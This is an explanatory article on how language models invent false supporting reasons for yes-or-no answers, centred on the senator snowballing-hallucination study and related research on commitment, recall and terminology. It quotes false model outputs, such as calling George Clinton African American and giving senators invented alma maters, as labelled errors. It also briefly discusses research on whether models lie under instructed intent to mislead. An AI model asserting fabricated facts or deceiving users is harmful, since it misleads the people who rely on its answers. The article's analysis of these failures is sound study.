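# Fabricated justifications in language model answers to yes-or-no questions about officeholders

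## What is a fabricated justification?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer a yes-or-no question with yes or no and then give reasons, which are sometimes false. A justification is fabricated if it contains at least one specific factual claim that is false and has no source, such as an invented date or a degree the person never earned. The problem is easiest to study with officeholders, people who hold or have held a public office such as senator or mayor, because claims about them can be checked against public records.

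In 2025 a user who was collecting odd chatbot errors asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether George Clinton would have personally faced racism as vice president. ChatGPT answered yes. It correctly identified Clinton as the fourth vice president of the United States, in office from 1805 to 1812, but then explained that as a "prominent African American figure" he would have faced prejudice in his private and professional life. Clinton was white. His parents were Irish immigrants, according to *George Clinton (1809-1812)*, a short biography from the University of Virginia's Miller Center. The mistake most likely came from his name, which he shares with a famous Black funk musician.

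The opening "yes" is the verdict, and everything ChatGPT offered to support it is the justification. Most of the justification is true. Someone who looked up the dates would have found them correct and might well have stopped checking. But the claim about race is the only part of the justification that supports the "yes".

The same user had first asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December, and chatbots often answered yes. When ChatGPT had room to explain, it added that December was "part of their natural environment", which is consistent with the yes but doesn't explain it. The user suspected that the error came from the many news stories about mammoths that survived on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, for thousands of years after the others had died out. The answer switched to no when the question specified mainland mammoths. This was one person's informal testing, and the newer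 GPT-5 got both the Clinton and the mammoth questions right. But researchers have found newer models, including some that reason before they reply, inventing support for false claims too.

### How a model writes an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and whatever it has already written. For a question q and an answer made of tokens w₁ to wₙ:

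P(w₁ … wₙ | q) = P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

If the first token is "Yes", that "Yes" becomes part of the input for every later token. The order of the answer and the reasons matters because the model generates the reasons with the answer already in its input.

A decoding rule uses the model's probabilities to choose which token appears. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, after a temperature setting (T) has sharpened or flattened them. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 40%. Greedy decoding outputs "Yes" on every run, and the reader never learns how close the probabilities were. Sampling at temperature 1 produces "No" in about four runs out of ten. At temperature 0.7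 the share falls to about 36%, and at 0.2 to about 12%. With sampling, the same model can therefore answer the same question "Yes" in one run and "No" in another, and give reasons for both answers.

Details vary in the same way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

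Models learn to predict tokens in pretraining, when developers fit them to an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with suitable replies, which teaches it to answer. Developers usually add training on ratings of the model's replies. Kalai and colleagues note that such methods reduce false statements, but they warn against blaming word-by-word generation for the ones that remain, since people also speak one word at a time. They argue that errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language, whatever its architecture. Token-by-token writing can explain why a justification leans towards a verdict that is already there, but not why the model lacks the facts.

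Developers train reasoning models, by contrast, to write out intermediate work before the visible answer, so the verdict comes after a long stretch of other text. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned each of roughly 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into queries ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Switching reasoning on raised accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points, and the reasoning models still failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims.

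The researchers then read 240 responses in which two of the models had backed a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed doubt in its intermediate work. In about 12%, the model invented evidence, almost always when the user had demanded evidence-based writing. A plain yes-or-no question about a senator applies much less pressure, so the 12% figure is not an estimate of how often models invent evidence in answers about officeholders. But the intermediate work can itself contain invented facts.

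### Right answers with wrong reasons

An answer's verdict and the reasons given for it can each be right or wrong independently. One example is the question of whether George Clinton served as vice president under more than one president. He did, under Thomas Jefferson and then James Madison. The answers below are made up to show the four combinations.

| Verdict | Reasons | Answer |
|---|---|---|
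| Right | True | Yes. Clinton served under Thomas Jefferson and then James Madison. |
| Right | False | Yes. Clinton served under John Adams and then Thomas Jefferson. |
| Wrong | True | No. Clinton won election alongside Thomas Jefferson in 1804 and died in office in 1812. |
| Wrong | False | No. Clinton died in 1808, while Jefferson was still president. |

The answer that mentions John Adams and the one that mentions a death in 1808 both contain fabricated justifications. The answer that gives the correct years of 1804 and 1812 does not, although its verdict is wrong. Jefferson left office in 1809, so those years support a yes, but the inference from them is wrong. A tester who scores only the verdict gives the John Adams answer full marks, as if it had named the right presidents, and counts the faulty inference and the invented death as the same kind of failure.

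Many right verdicts are likely to come with false reasons, because a verdict is easier to guess than a fact such as a date. Suppose a model guesses the answer to a yes-or-no question and also guesses a birthday to support it. If yes and no are equally common, it will get about half the verdicts right but almost none of the birthdays, since a date has hundreds of wrong values, so scoring only the verdicts would overstate what the model knows.

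The same asymmetry shows up in the mathematics that Kalai and colleagues use to explain false statements. They compare writing an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, and prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid responses, |E| the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ a measure of miscalibration that is small after pretraining. For a birthday |E| is 364, the middle term almost vanishes, and a model that cannot judge birthdays must write many false ones. For a bare yes or no, |V| and |E| are both one. The middle term is then 1, judging is wrong at most about half the time, and the inequality guarantees no errors at all. (They treat true-or-false questions with separate theorems.) The specific claims in a justification are where this inequality has force.

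*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes a "Right for Wrong Reason" test for this case. A model is told to answer a question correctly but give a false explanation and present it as sound. An evaluator model must then detect that the explanation is false. Because the false explanations are requested, the test measures whether models can detect them, not how often they occur unprompted.

### Hallucination, confabulation, guess or lie

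Most researchers would call the claim about Clinton's race a hallucination, and many dislike the word. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods but note that human hallucination is quite different because it involves perception. The computer scientist Mary Shaw has called the usage "appalling" because it treats software as a person and makes plain errors sound like quirks. A factual question underlies this dispute, namely whether the model in some sense had the right answer, or at least some sign that it didn't.

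Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, keep the term "hallucination" but restrict it to confident errors, which they classify with a test. Suppose a model answers that Clinton died in 1808. The tester rephrases the question without adding hints and varies the instructions and decoding settings. If any version produces the correct year, 1812, the error is a "semantic illusion", because the model could produce the fact but didn't. (The name comes from people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah.) If every version produces a confident error, the error is a confabulation. If no version produces the correct year but some produce "I don't know", the case counts as expressed uncertainty, not hallucination.

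The labels usually settle after about ten rephrasings. They still depend on how many rephrasings the tester tries, because one more could always change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse.

Few researchers distinguish between these things. In the same work, Kim and colleagues found that only 35% of the papers they audited defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but 4 reported making this distinction themselves.

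"Confabulation" is an older term in medicine, where it means filling a gap in memory with a false account and no intention to deceive. The best argument for using it here comes from split-brain patients, who had surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres. When the right hemisphere prompted an action, patients would confidently explain it, even though the left hemisphere, which controls speech, had no access to the real cause. A justification that a model writes to fit an existing "yes" looks a lot like this. But the word no longer has one meaning. *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of scientific errors, uses it for any fluent and plausible text with subtle inaccuracies, whether or not the model could have done better. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses "provoked confabulation" for people answering a question when they don't know the answer.

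Scott Alexander (2026), in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, argues that hallucinations should be called guesses. A student who doesn't know the answer to an exam question writes something down because it might earn a point, and training puts a model in the same position. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about benchmarks, most of which give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has the higher expected score. Alexander's essay originally had "lies" in its title, because research had found that features associated with deception were active while a model was hallucinating. Friends talked him out of it. The model is giving its best guess and has no better answer to hide.

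The word "guess" still implies that the model represents its uncertainty internally, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into interpretable parts, and found signals that track whether the model recognises a person or thing. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such signals mainly reflect recall rather than truth. It finds that when a falsehood comes from an association learned in training, the model's internal processing resembles that of a correct answer.

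Both findings could hold for officeholders. A model may well carry a sign that it doesn't recognise an obscure mayor, and "guess" would then be a fair word for what it writes about that mayor's education. But any large model will recognise the name George Clinton. If the false claim came from confusion with the musician, the association was strong, and there may have been no sign of doubt for the model to ignore.

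Lying also requires an intent to mislead. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines the probability of hallucination as 1 − P(truth), and the probability of lying as 1 − P(truth | lying intent), for questions to which the model has the answer. The intent comes from instructions, such as an order to mislead or to sell a product at any cost. Nobody gave ChatGPT a reason to mislead anyone about an early vice president. "Lie" and "semantic illusion" imply that the model had the right answer available. "Guess" implies at most that it had some indication of its own ignorance, and "confabulation" in the medical sense implies neither.

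One advantage of "fabricated" is that it describes the claim, which a reader with access to the records can check without settling any of this. The term is also fairly popular. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication" to the alternatives.

### Why officeholders make a good test

Officeholders leave dated records of their terms and districts, and often of their education, while for most people a chatbot might describe, there is no public list to check a claim against. Many offices also have a complete list of holders, so a checker can establish that nobody with a given name ever held the seat. Researchers have used this by asking models about United States senators.

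Checking matters more than usual here because these false claims look just like true ones. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* gives the example of a made-up answer about retirement accounts that gets the rules wrong but uses only terms from the field. Software that compares this answer with a correct one by vocabulary has little basis for telling them apart. A wrong year or district in a claim about an officeholder is no easier to spot.

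Shared names add to the difficulty. George Clinton's nephew, George Clinton Jr., represented New York in the House from February 1805 to March 1809, while his uncle was vice president. An earlier George Clinton was governor of New York when it was a British colony. A model that confuses these men will produce claims with the right surname, state and sometimes years, so a reader will need the dated entries for each office to tell the men apart.

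Many officeholders are also obscure, which should make errors common. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Plenty of state legislators and small-town mayors must be mentioned roughly that rarely, because they have a full official record but almost nothing else is written about them.

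The records also have gaps. A list of vice presidents and their terms would have confirmed every date in ChatGPT's answer about Clinton, but information about his race had to come from a biography.

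## How often did models invent a senator?

The main evidence on fabricated justifications about officeholders comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) asked language models 500 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state had ever had a US senator who went to a given university. The right answer was always no, so a model that answered yes had to name someone who didn't fit. In the spring of 2023, GPT-4 did this on 435 of the questions.

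In the examples the researchers printed, GPT-4 named real senators from the right state but misstated where they had studied.

To build the questions, the researchers paired every state with twelve leading universities, such as MIT, Duke and Dartmouth, and manually removed the pairs for which such a senator existed. They avoided universities on a *U.S. News & World Report* list of the top ten colleges for members of Congress. Fifty states and twelve universities make 600 pairs, so the correct answer was yes for at most 100 of them.

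The models answered each question without examples or special instructions, under greedy decoding. In the first version of the paper, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested only GPT-3.5 (which they called ChatGPT) and GPT-4. The 2024 version added Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, and a rerun of both GPT models from March 2024. Two companion sets of 500 questions asked whether a number was prime (the correct answer was always yes) and whether a list of one-way flights connected two cities (always no).

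### Asking again in a fresh session

One question was whether New Hampshire had had a senator whose alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale, who served from 1847 to 1853 and again from 1855 to 1865. It added that Hale had graduated from Bowdoin College in 1827 and then attended law school at the University of Pennsylvania.

The researchers then asked two more questions in a new session, which did not include GPT-4's earlier answer. When they asked whether Hale had represented New Hampshire, GPT-4 answered yes and gave the same dates. It answered no when asked whether the University of Pennsylvania was his alma mater, and named Bowdoin instead.

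Zhang and colleagues call this a snowballed hallucination, meaning a false claim that a model makes to support an earlier error and rejects when asked about it separately. The rejection distinguishes it from ordinary ignorance, because a model with no information about Hale's education would have no basis for rejecting the claim. They attribute the claim to the model keeping its justification consistent with the "yes" it has already written.

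Sometimes the model repeats the false claim when checked. Asked whether North Carolina had ever had a senator from Dartmouth, GPT-4 said yes and named Willis Smith, a senator from 1950 to 1953. In the fresh session it again said that Smith had gone to Dartmouth, and added that he graduated in 1917. Smith never attended Dartmouth, so the graduation year was fabricated too. The researchers counted this as a hallucination but not a snowballed one. A user who relied on the check would have been more confident in the false answer.

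The table gives the senator results for each model. The percentages in the last column are shares of the wrong answers.

| Model | Wrong "yes", out of 500 | False claims rejected in a fresh session |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, spring 2023 | 153 (30.6%) | 98 (64.1%) |
| GPT-4, spring 2023 | 435 (87.0%) | 323 (74.3%) |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 265 (53.0%) | 257 (97.0%) |
| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 371 (74.2%) | 363 (77.1% or 97.8%) |
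| GPT-4, March 2024 | 263 (52.6%) | 237 (90.1%) |

The researchers found that models always justified their wrong answers. No suitable senator existed, so the justification for a wrong yes had to contain something false, and the error rate is also the rate of fabricated justifications. Snowballed hallucinations are a subset of these fabrications. In 2023, GPT-4 produced them on 323 of the 500 questions (64.6%), and on another 112 it failed to reject its own false claim.

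GPT-4 did far worse than the older GPT-3.5 in 2023, but by March 2024 GPT-3.5 was doing worse. With 500 questions, chance could shift a rate by only about four percentage points in either direction, so it can't explain GPT-3.5's rise from 30.6% to 74.2%. OpenAI was updating both models throughout this period, and the researchers warned that a rerun might give different numbers.

Some of the printed figures are wrong or inconsistent:

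- The paper gives GPT-3.5's rejection rate as 68.6%, but 98 out of 153 is 64.1%. The misprint feeds into the 67% average in the abstract, which should be about 66%.
- For GPT-3.5 in March 2024, one table has 371 wrong answers and another has 471. Each percentage matches the count beside it, so the tables can't settle which is right. With 471 errors, the error rate would be 94.2%. With 371, the rejection rate would be 97.8% and not the printed 77.1%.
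- The paper announces twelve universities and lists eleven. The University of Pennsylvania, from the Hale question, is not on the list. Neither is Princeton, which appears in an example from a harder version of the test.

None of this changes the finding that the models often made false claims about senators and then rejected most of them. But the exact rejection rates are less reliable than the error rates, partly because of the misprints.

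The Hale example shows one reason. GPT-4 had already named Bowdoin in its first answer and had invented the law school. The follow-up asked only about Hale's alma mater, so a model could consistently answer "No, Bowdoin" and still assert that he studied law in Pennsylvania afterwards. The follow-up showed that GPT-4's "yes" was unsupported, but it didn't directly test the claim about law school.

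The right answer to the follow-up question about the university is also always no, so a model that said no every time would seem to have caught all its own mistakes. Llama's 97.0% is hard to interpret without knowing how often it would also have rejected a senator's real university, and the researchers published no figures on that.

### Changing the settings and the prompt

Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the errors. The table shows the share of senator questions that each model got wrong. The last row is for the harder version of the test, with three states in each question.

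| Setting | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 30.6% | 87.0% | 53.0% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 31.0% | 84.6% | 63.0% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 32.6% | 84.6% | 53.4% |
| Beam search | not tested | not tested | 73.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 0% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Three states, step by step | 39.6% | 60.2% | not tested |

Temperature made little difference to the GPT models' error rates, which suggests that GPT-4 was rarely close to undecided. If it had given "Yes" a probability of only 60% on the questions it got wrong, sampling at temperature 0.9 would have changed about 39% of those answers to "No". Instead, its error rate fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Llama's error rate rose by ten points at 0.6 and fell almost to its starting level at 0.9, which the researchers don't explain.

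Beam search keeps several partial answers going at once, in this case ten, and selects the one whose tokens are most probable overall. In theory, it could correct a bad first word. An answer that begins with "No" might be slightly less probable at first but become the more probable one once the "Yes" answer has to name a senator. The researchers could test this only on Llama, because OpenAI's models didn't offer the necessary access. Llama's error rate fell from 49.6% to 35.2% on the prime number questions but rose from 53.0% to 73.0% on the senator questions, possibly because a fluent sentence about a real senator is quite probable text even when the university is wrong.

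The largest improvement came from adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Without it, GPT-4 began its answers with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time across the three sets of questions, and GPT-3.5 about 98%. With it, neither model answered any senator question wrong. Llama still got 200 of the 500 wrong. When asked separately about the false claims in those 200 answers, it rejected 197 of them.

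The improvement also depended on the question being simple. In a harder version, the researchers asked which of three states had ever had a senator who attended a given university. The correct answer was again none. Even with the step-by-step instruction, GPT-3.5 got 198 of 500 questions wrong and GPT-4 got 301 wrong. GPT-3.5 afterwards rejected 60.6% of its false claims, and GPT-4 rejected 68.4%. The researchers read the answers and found that the models had again committed to an answer early.

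Three states give a model three chances to go wrong, but this can't be the whole explanation. If a model wrongly accepts each state with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole question wrong with probability

1 − (1 − p)³

GPT-4's 60.2% corresponds to a p of about 26%, and GPT-3.5's 39.6% to about 15%. On single states with the same instruction, both models made no errors.

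The wording also changed. "Was there ever a US senator" leaves open whether there was one, while "Which of the following states" suggests that at least one state qualifies. Some of the extra errors may come from models accepting that suggestion, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the added work of checking three states. Asking "Did any of these states" would have made the comparison fairer.

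### A test with only one right answer

The correct answer to every senator question is no, so a program that always answered "No" would score 100%. The researchers chose these questions deliberately, because a wrong yes forces the model to produce a specific claim that they can check. But the test can't measure how often models wrongly answer no.

Suppose the test also included pairs with a true yes. Let F be the share of false pairs to which a model says yes, and H the share of true pairs to which it says yes. Its average accuracy over the two kinds is

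(H + 1 − F) / 2

The program that always says no has F = 0 and H = 0, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing. The senator questions measure F but not H. For GPT-4 in 2023, F was 0.87, so its average accuracy could not have exceeded 56.5% even if it had recognised every true pair. With the step-by-step instruction, F was 0, so the average could be anything from 50% to 100%. A high error rate on this test is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but a low one is only weak evidence that the problem has gone.

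This flaw has misled researchers before. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that GPT-4 had become much worse at identifying primes between its March and June 2023 versions, but all their test numbers were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Much of the apparent decline came from this change. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor said there was no evidence that the model had lost any capability, though its behaviour had changed.

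The senator results for March 2024 could have a similar cause. GPT-3.5's error rate more than doubled in a year, and the model seems unlikely to have lost that much information about where senators studied. A stronger tendency to answer yes to such questions would produce the same numbers. GPT-4's improvement from 87.0% to 52.6% could equally come from a shift towards answering no.

A general bias toward "yes" can't explain all of these errors. In 2023 GPT-4 wrongly answered yes to 87.0% of the senator questions and 88.4% of the flight questions, but it wrongly classified 74.8% of the primes as not prime. A model with only a general bias toward yes would have done well on the primes. If default guesses are responsible, they must differ from one type of question to another.

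The step-by-step result is harder to judge. To be certain that no senator from a state attended a particular university, a model would have to check every senator the state has ever had. It might instead recall a few, find no match and conclude that there was none. That answer is always right on this test, so a model could improve by recalling the relevant facts or only by becoming more cautious. The researchers printed no step-by-step answer to a senator question, so readers can't tell which happened.

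Some evidence suggests that caution alone doesn't explain GPT-4's answers. Under the same instruction, it still named states in 60.2% of the three-state questions, so the instruction didn't make it answer no to everything. It had also rejected about three quarters of its own false claims in separate sessions, which suggests that it could often recall where an individual senator studied. Recall and caution probably both contributed. Restoring the removed pairs, with their true yes answers, would give a first estimate of how much each contributed. The rest of the answer key is also worth checking against public records, since the researchers compiled it by hand.

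The questions have since spread to settings where the flaw matters more. In *Adding the Snowball Hallucination detection datasets*, Ofir Press, one of the researchers, proposed all three sets for a public leaderboard, reasoning that they were just yes-or-no questions. A model that always said no would have topped such a leaderboard on both the senators and the flights. The senator questions are also in garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses, although it doesn't run them by default. Its detector for them is called "DontStartYes", and a model that started every answer with "No" would presumably pass.

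### Later models

The largest reuse of the questions is in the benchmark *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), which put them to 14 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3. *HALoGEN* added an instruction to answer yes or no first, then name the senator if the answer was yes. Asked about Kentucky and the University of Pennsylvania, Mixtral answered yes and named John Breckinridge.

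Their score is the share of false items in an answer, averaged over all answers, with the yes or no counted as one item and each name as another. They report only a combined score for the senators, primes and flights, so it doesn't give an error rate for senators alone. GPT-4 Turbo scored 86%, where lower is better, and Llama-3-70B scored 87%. RedPajama 3B, a small and generally weak model, had the best score of the 14 models, at 39%.

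That ranking probably reflects default guesses more than knowledge. A program that always said no would score 0% on the senators and the flights, but 100% on the primes, because its "no" and any factors it gave would be false. Its combined score would be 33%, better than every model in the benchmark.

Ravichander and colleagues also looked into where the false claims about senators came from. They took 500 cases for each of six models and compared the universities the models had named with those in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Then they searched for both in text of the kind used for training. The Llama models' training data is not public, so for those models they searched C4, a large collection of web pages. The senator's real university often appeared in the text they searched. This fits the results of the fresh-session check, since a model trained on the correct information could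 have learned it, but it doesn't prove that the model did learn it, or that the Llama models' training data matched C4.

Nobody appears to have published an error rate on the senator questions for any model released in 2025 or 2026. The figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 show that widely used chatbots once made up senators' educations at very high rates, but they can't be used to estimate how often chatbots do so today.

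*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) provides newer evidence on snowballing in general, based on claim-by-claim checks of long answers from Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 models. In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the largest, which has about 13 times as many parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. Larger models made fewer false claims overall. After a true claim, the next one was false 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the largest. Multiplying by the factors above gives roughly 80% and 50% after a false claim, so the larger model was more accurate in both cases, but its accuracy fell more after a mistake.

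False claims could also cluster because a model knows little about a topic. To reduce this problem, Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both true and false claims, and the effect remained. But an answer can move from a familiar part of a topic to an unfamiliar one, so ignorance may still explain some of the clustering. Chakrabarti also used a stronger model to steer the models, as they wrote, away from tokens on which the two disagreed unusually strongly. When he did this only between a false claim and the next claim, it prevented 21% to 60% of the false claims that would have followed. This is better evidence that one error helps to cause another, although the answers were long descriptions rather than verdicts about senators.

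## Why does a model commit to a verdict and then defend it?

A model that opens with "Yes" does so before naming any senators, and the rest of its answer then has to fit that verdict. Zhang and colleagues explained the invented senators this way, and researchers have since tested parts of the explanation, though mostly on other kinds of questions. This explanation doesn't cover why a model gives a verdict instead of answering "I don't know." That seems to depend on how familiar the names are and on how developers score their models.

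### One pass for the whole search

A model produces each token by running the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. A hard question gets no more layers than an easy one, so the model can do more computation only by writing more tokens, each of which adds another pass through the layers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 nearly always gave the verdict first, so they had only one pass to find it.

The senator question asks for a lot in that pass. For New Hampshire and the University of Pennsylvania, the answer is yes only if

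there is a person s such that (s was a senator for New Hampshire) and (s attended Pennsylvania)

About 2,000 people have served in the US Senate, or roughly 40 per state. To rule them all out, a model would have to recall where each one studied, without being given any names. The follow-up question names John P. Hale, so it requires only one fact. GPT-4 could therefore get the original question wrong and the follow-up right if it didn't retrieve what it had learned about Hale the first time.

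Zhang and colleagues make a stronger argument about their prime numbers and flights, based on a theorem about transformers, the type of network behind these models. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, published in 2023, shows that in a single pass, a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit of fixed depth can solve these problems for inputs of any length, as long as the circuit can grow wider. Finding a route means following one flight after another, and the number of steps grows with the map. If route-finding were in TC⁰, every problem that a computer can solve with very little working memory would be too, and most theorists doubt that.

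The argument for primes is weaker. Zhang and colleagues point out that testing for primes could be in TC⁰ only if it could also be done with that very small memory, but they don't show that this is impossible. They also note that the limit applies only above a certain level of difficulty. Their flight questions involved 12 flights among 14 cities, and a theorem about ever-larger maps can't prove that a particular model must fail on a map of that size.

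The argument doesn't apply to the senators. A system could check all 40 people in parallel, because no check depends on the result of another, and then determine whether any passed. A shallow, wide circuit is well suited to this. If models can't do the search in one pass, the reason must be how they store and retrieve facts.

Models can chain two facts in one forward pass. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features representing Texas became active before the model produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model produced "Sacramento" instead.

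However, the model may look up the second fact too late. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied queries such as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The models tended to identify the performer in their early layers and look up the spouse in later ones, where the necessary information may no longer be accessible. The researchers then copied a model's internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one, in effect giving it extra layers. For up to 66% of the queries a model had got wrong, at least one such transfer produced the right answer. They tried many pairs of layers and counted any success, so this is an upper limit on what extra depth could achieve.

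In both experiments, the model had to find only one intermediate fact, such as the state Dallas is in or the performer of "Imagine". A question about New Hampshire's senators requires a search through dozens of people. A model that can't complete the search may rely on a general impression, for example that a famous university has probably produced a senator for most states. That guess would be reasonable, but Zhang and colleagues kept only the pairs of state and university for which it was wrong.

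### When a name is familiar but the facts are missing

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to decline questions by default. Features that promote refusal are active when a user asks a question, unless something suppresses them, as features that respond to well-known people do. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

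The same mechanism can misfire without interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model couldn't recall a paper he had written.

*Do I Know This Entity?* provides similar evidence from Google's Gemma models. Strengthening the signals for a familiar name made the model invent attributes for things it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Strengthening the signals for an unfamiliar name made it refuse questions about things it did recognise. These results show that the signals help cause the behaviour.

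A model should therefore be more likely to answer "I don't know" about an obscure mayor than about a moderately famous senator, whose name it recognises but whose education it may not have learned. Kalai and colleagues make the related point that a model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to judge its confidence each time.

The senator questions name a very familiar state and university, but no person. We don't know whether this familiarity suppressed the refusal in GPT-4, because nobody outside OpenAI can trace its internal activity in this way. The experiments on Claude and Gemma don't settle this either, because they asked about one named person or thing at a time. Lindsey and colleagues also got a satisfying account from their method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

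### Was the right answer available?

A model can give a wrong answer even when the right one was available to it. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured how much probability models put on the right answer at the commitment step, when a model produces the token that fixes its answer. They gave 3,000 short trivia questions to each of 18 open Qwen and Llama models, nine instruction-tuned and nine base, all using greedy decoding.

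The same answer can start in several ways, so the researchers add up the probabilities of all its possible first tokens:

P_mass(t; c) = Σ P(v | Q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over every token v in S_c

Here Q is the question, t the step, c the answer, y₁ to yₜ₋₁ the tokens already written, and S_c the set of tokens that can begin the answer.

In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 24.4%, "C" (for "Cathedral") 13.1% and "St" 11.5%, for a total of 50.1% including rarer variants. "Mos", the start of "Moscow", had 31.2%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable single token, so the model wrote "Mos" even though the right answer was more probable overall.

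Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the right answer had a P_mass of at least 0.2. In the instruction-tuned models, between 16% and 47% of errors were commitment failures, and the share rose with model size. The table shows a selection of these results.

| Instruction-tuned model | Wrong answers, out of 3,000 | Commitment failures | Commitment failures with a wrong first token |
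|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 |

Commitment failures rose in number as well as in share of errors, so the larger share does not come only from a drop in other errors. The largest Llama model made 379 more commitment failures than the smallest, although it made 900 fewer errors overall.

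These figures probably overstate how often the right answer was available. In about 80% of commitment failures, the first token was right and the error came later. If the answer is Adam Smith and a model writes "Adam Levine", the measure counts the probability of "Adam" towards the right answer, though the model may have favoured "Adam Levine" from the start. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. Commitment failures with a wrong first token make up between 3% and 10% of all errors.

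Their explanation for those cases is also weaker than their summary suggests. They emphasise that the right answer lost because its probability was spread over several spellings, as with Saint Basil's. But in Qwen3.5-9B, the right answer had an average probability of about 26% in the failures, nearly all of it on one spelling, compared with about 79% in the correct answers used for comparison. Most of the difference was therefore in the right answer's total probability, not in how that probability was divided among spellings. When the researchers added up the probabilities of the spellings before choosing a token, they corrected only about 2% of these failures in the two largest instruction-tuned models and about 6% in the base versions.

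Instruction tuning has a clearer effect. When the first token was wrong, the average probability the model had given it rose from 31% in the smallest tuned Qwen model to 57% in the largest, and from 33% to 49% in the tuned Llama models. In base models it mostly stayed near 30% whatever their size. The higher probabilities would make larger tuned models sound surer when wrong and make resampling less likely to produce a different answer. Tuning can't explain the high share of commitment failures, though, since the two largest base models had shares of 40% and 42%.

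Large tuned models also settled on whole phrases early. Some errors began with the same two tokens as the right answer and then diverged, as when "George Washington" becomes "George Washington Carver". In these cases, once Qwen2.5-72B had written the first token, it gave the second nearly all the probability. The average entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, was 0.05, roughly what results when one token has 99% of the probability. Answers about officeholders who share part of a name with somebody more famous seem especially prone to this kind of error.

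This part of the study included no yes-or-no questions. On such a question, a model with no information might give "Yes" and "No" 50% each, so a 20% threshold would mean little. GPT-4 was rarely close to undecided on the senator questions, so its errors there were probably of a different kind. What it had learned about individual senators had not made "No" a likely first word.

The results for longer answers conflict. Yeom and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to reply in a complete sentence. They report an average P_mass of 0.77 for wrong answers in the main text, but an appendix describes it as near zero throughout. The appendix leaves out ambiguous answers, which may explain part of the gap. Until someone resolves the conflict, the measure is reliable only for answers of one to three tokens, which are much shorter than a justification.

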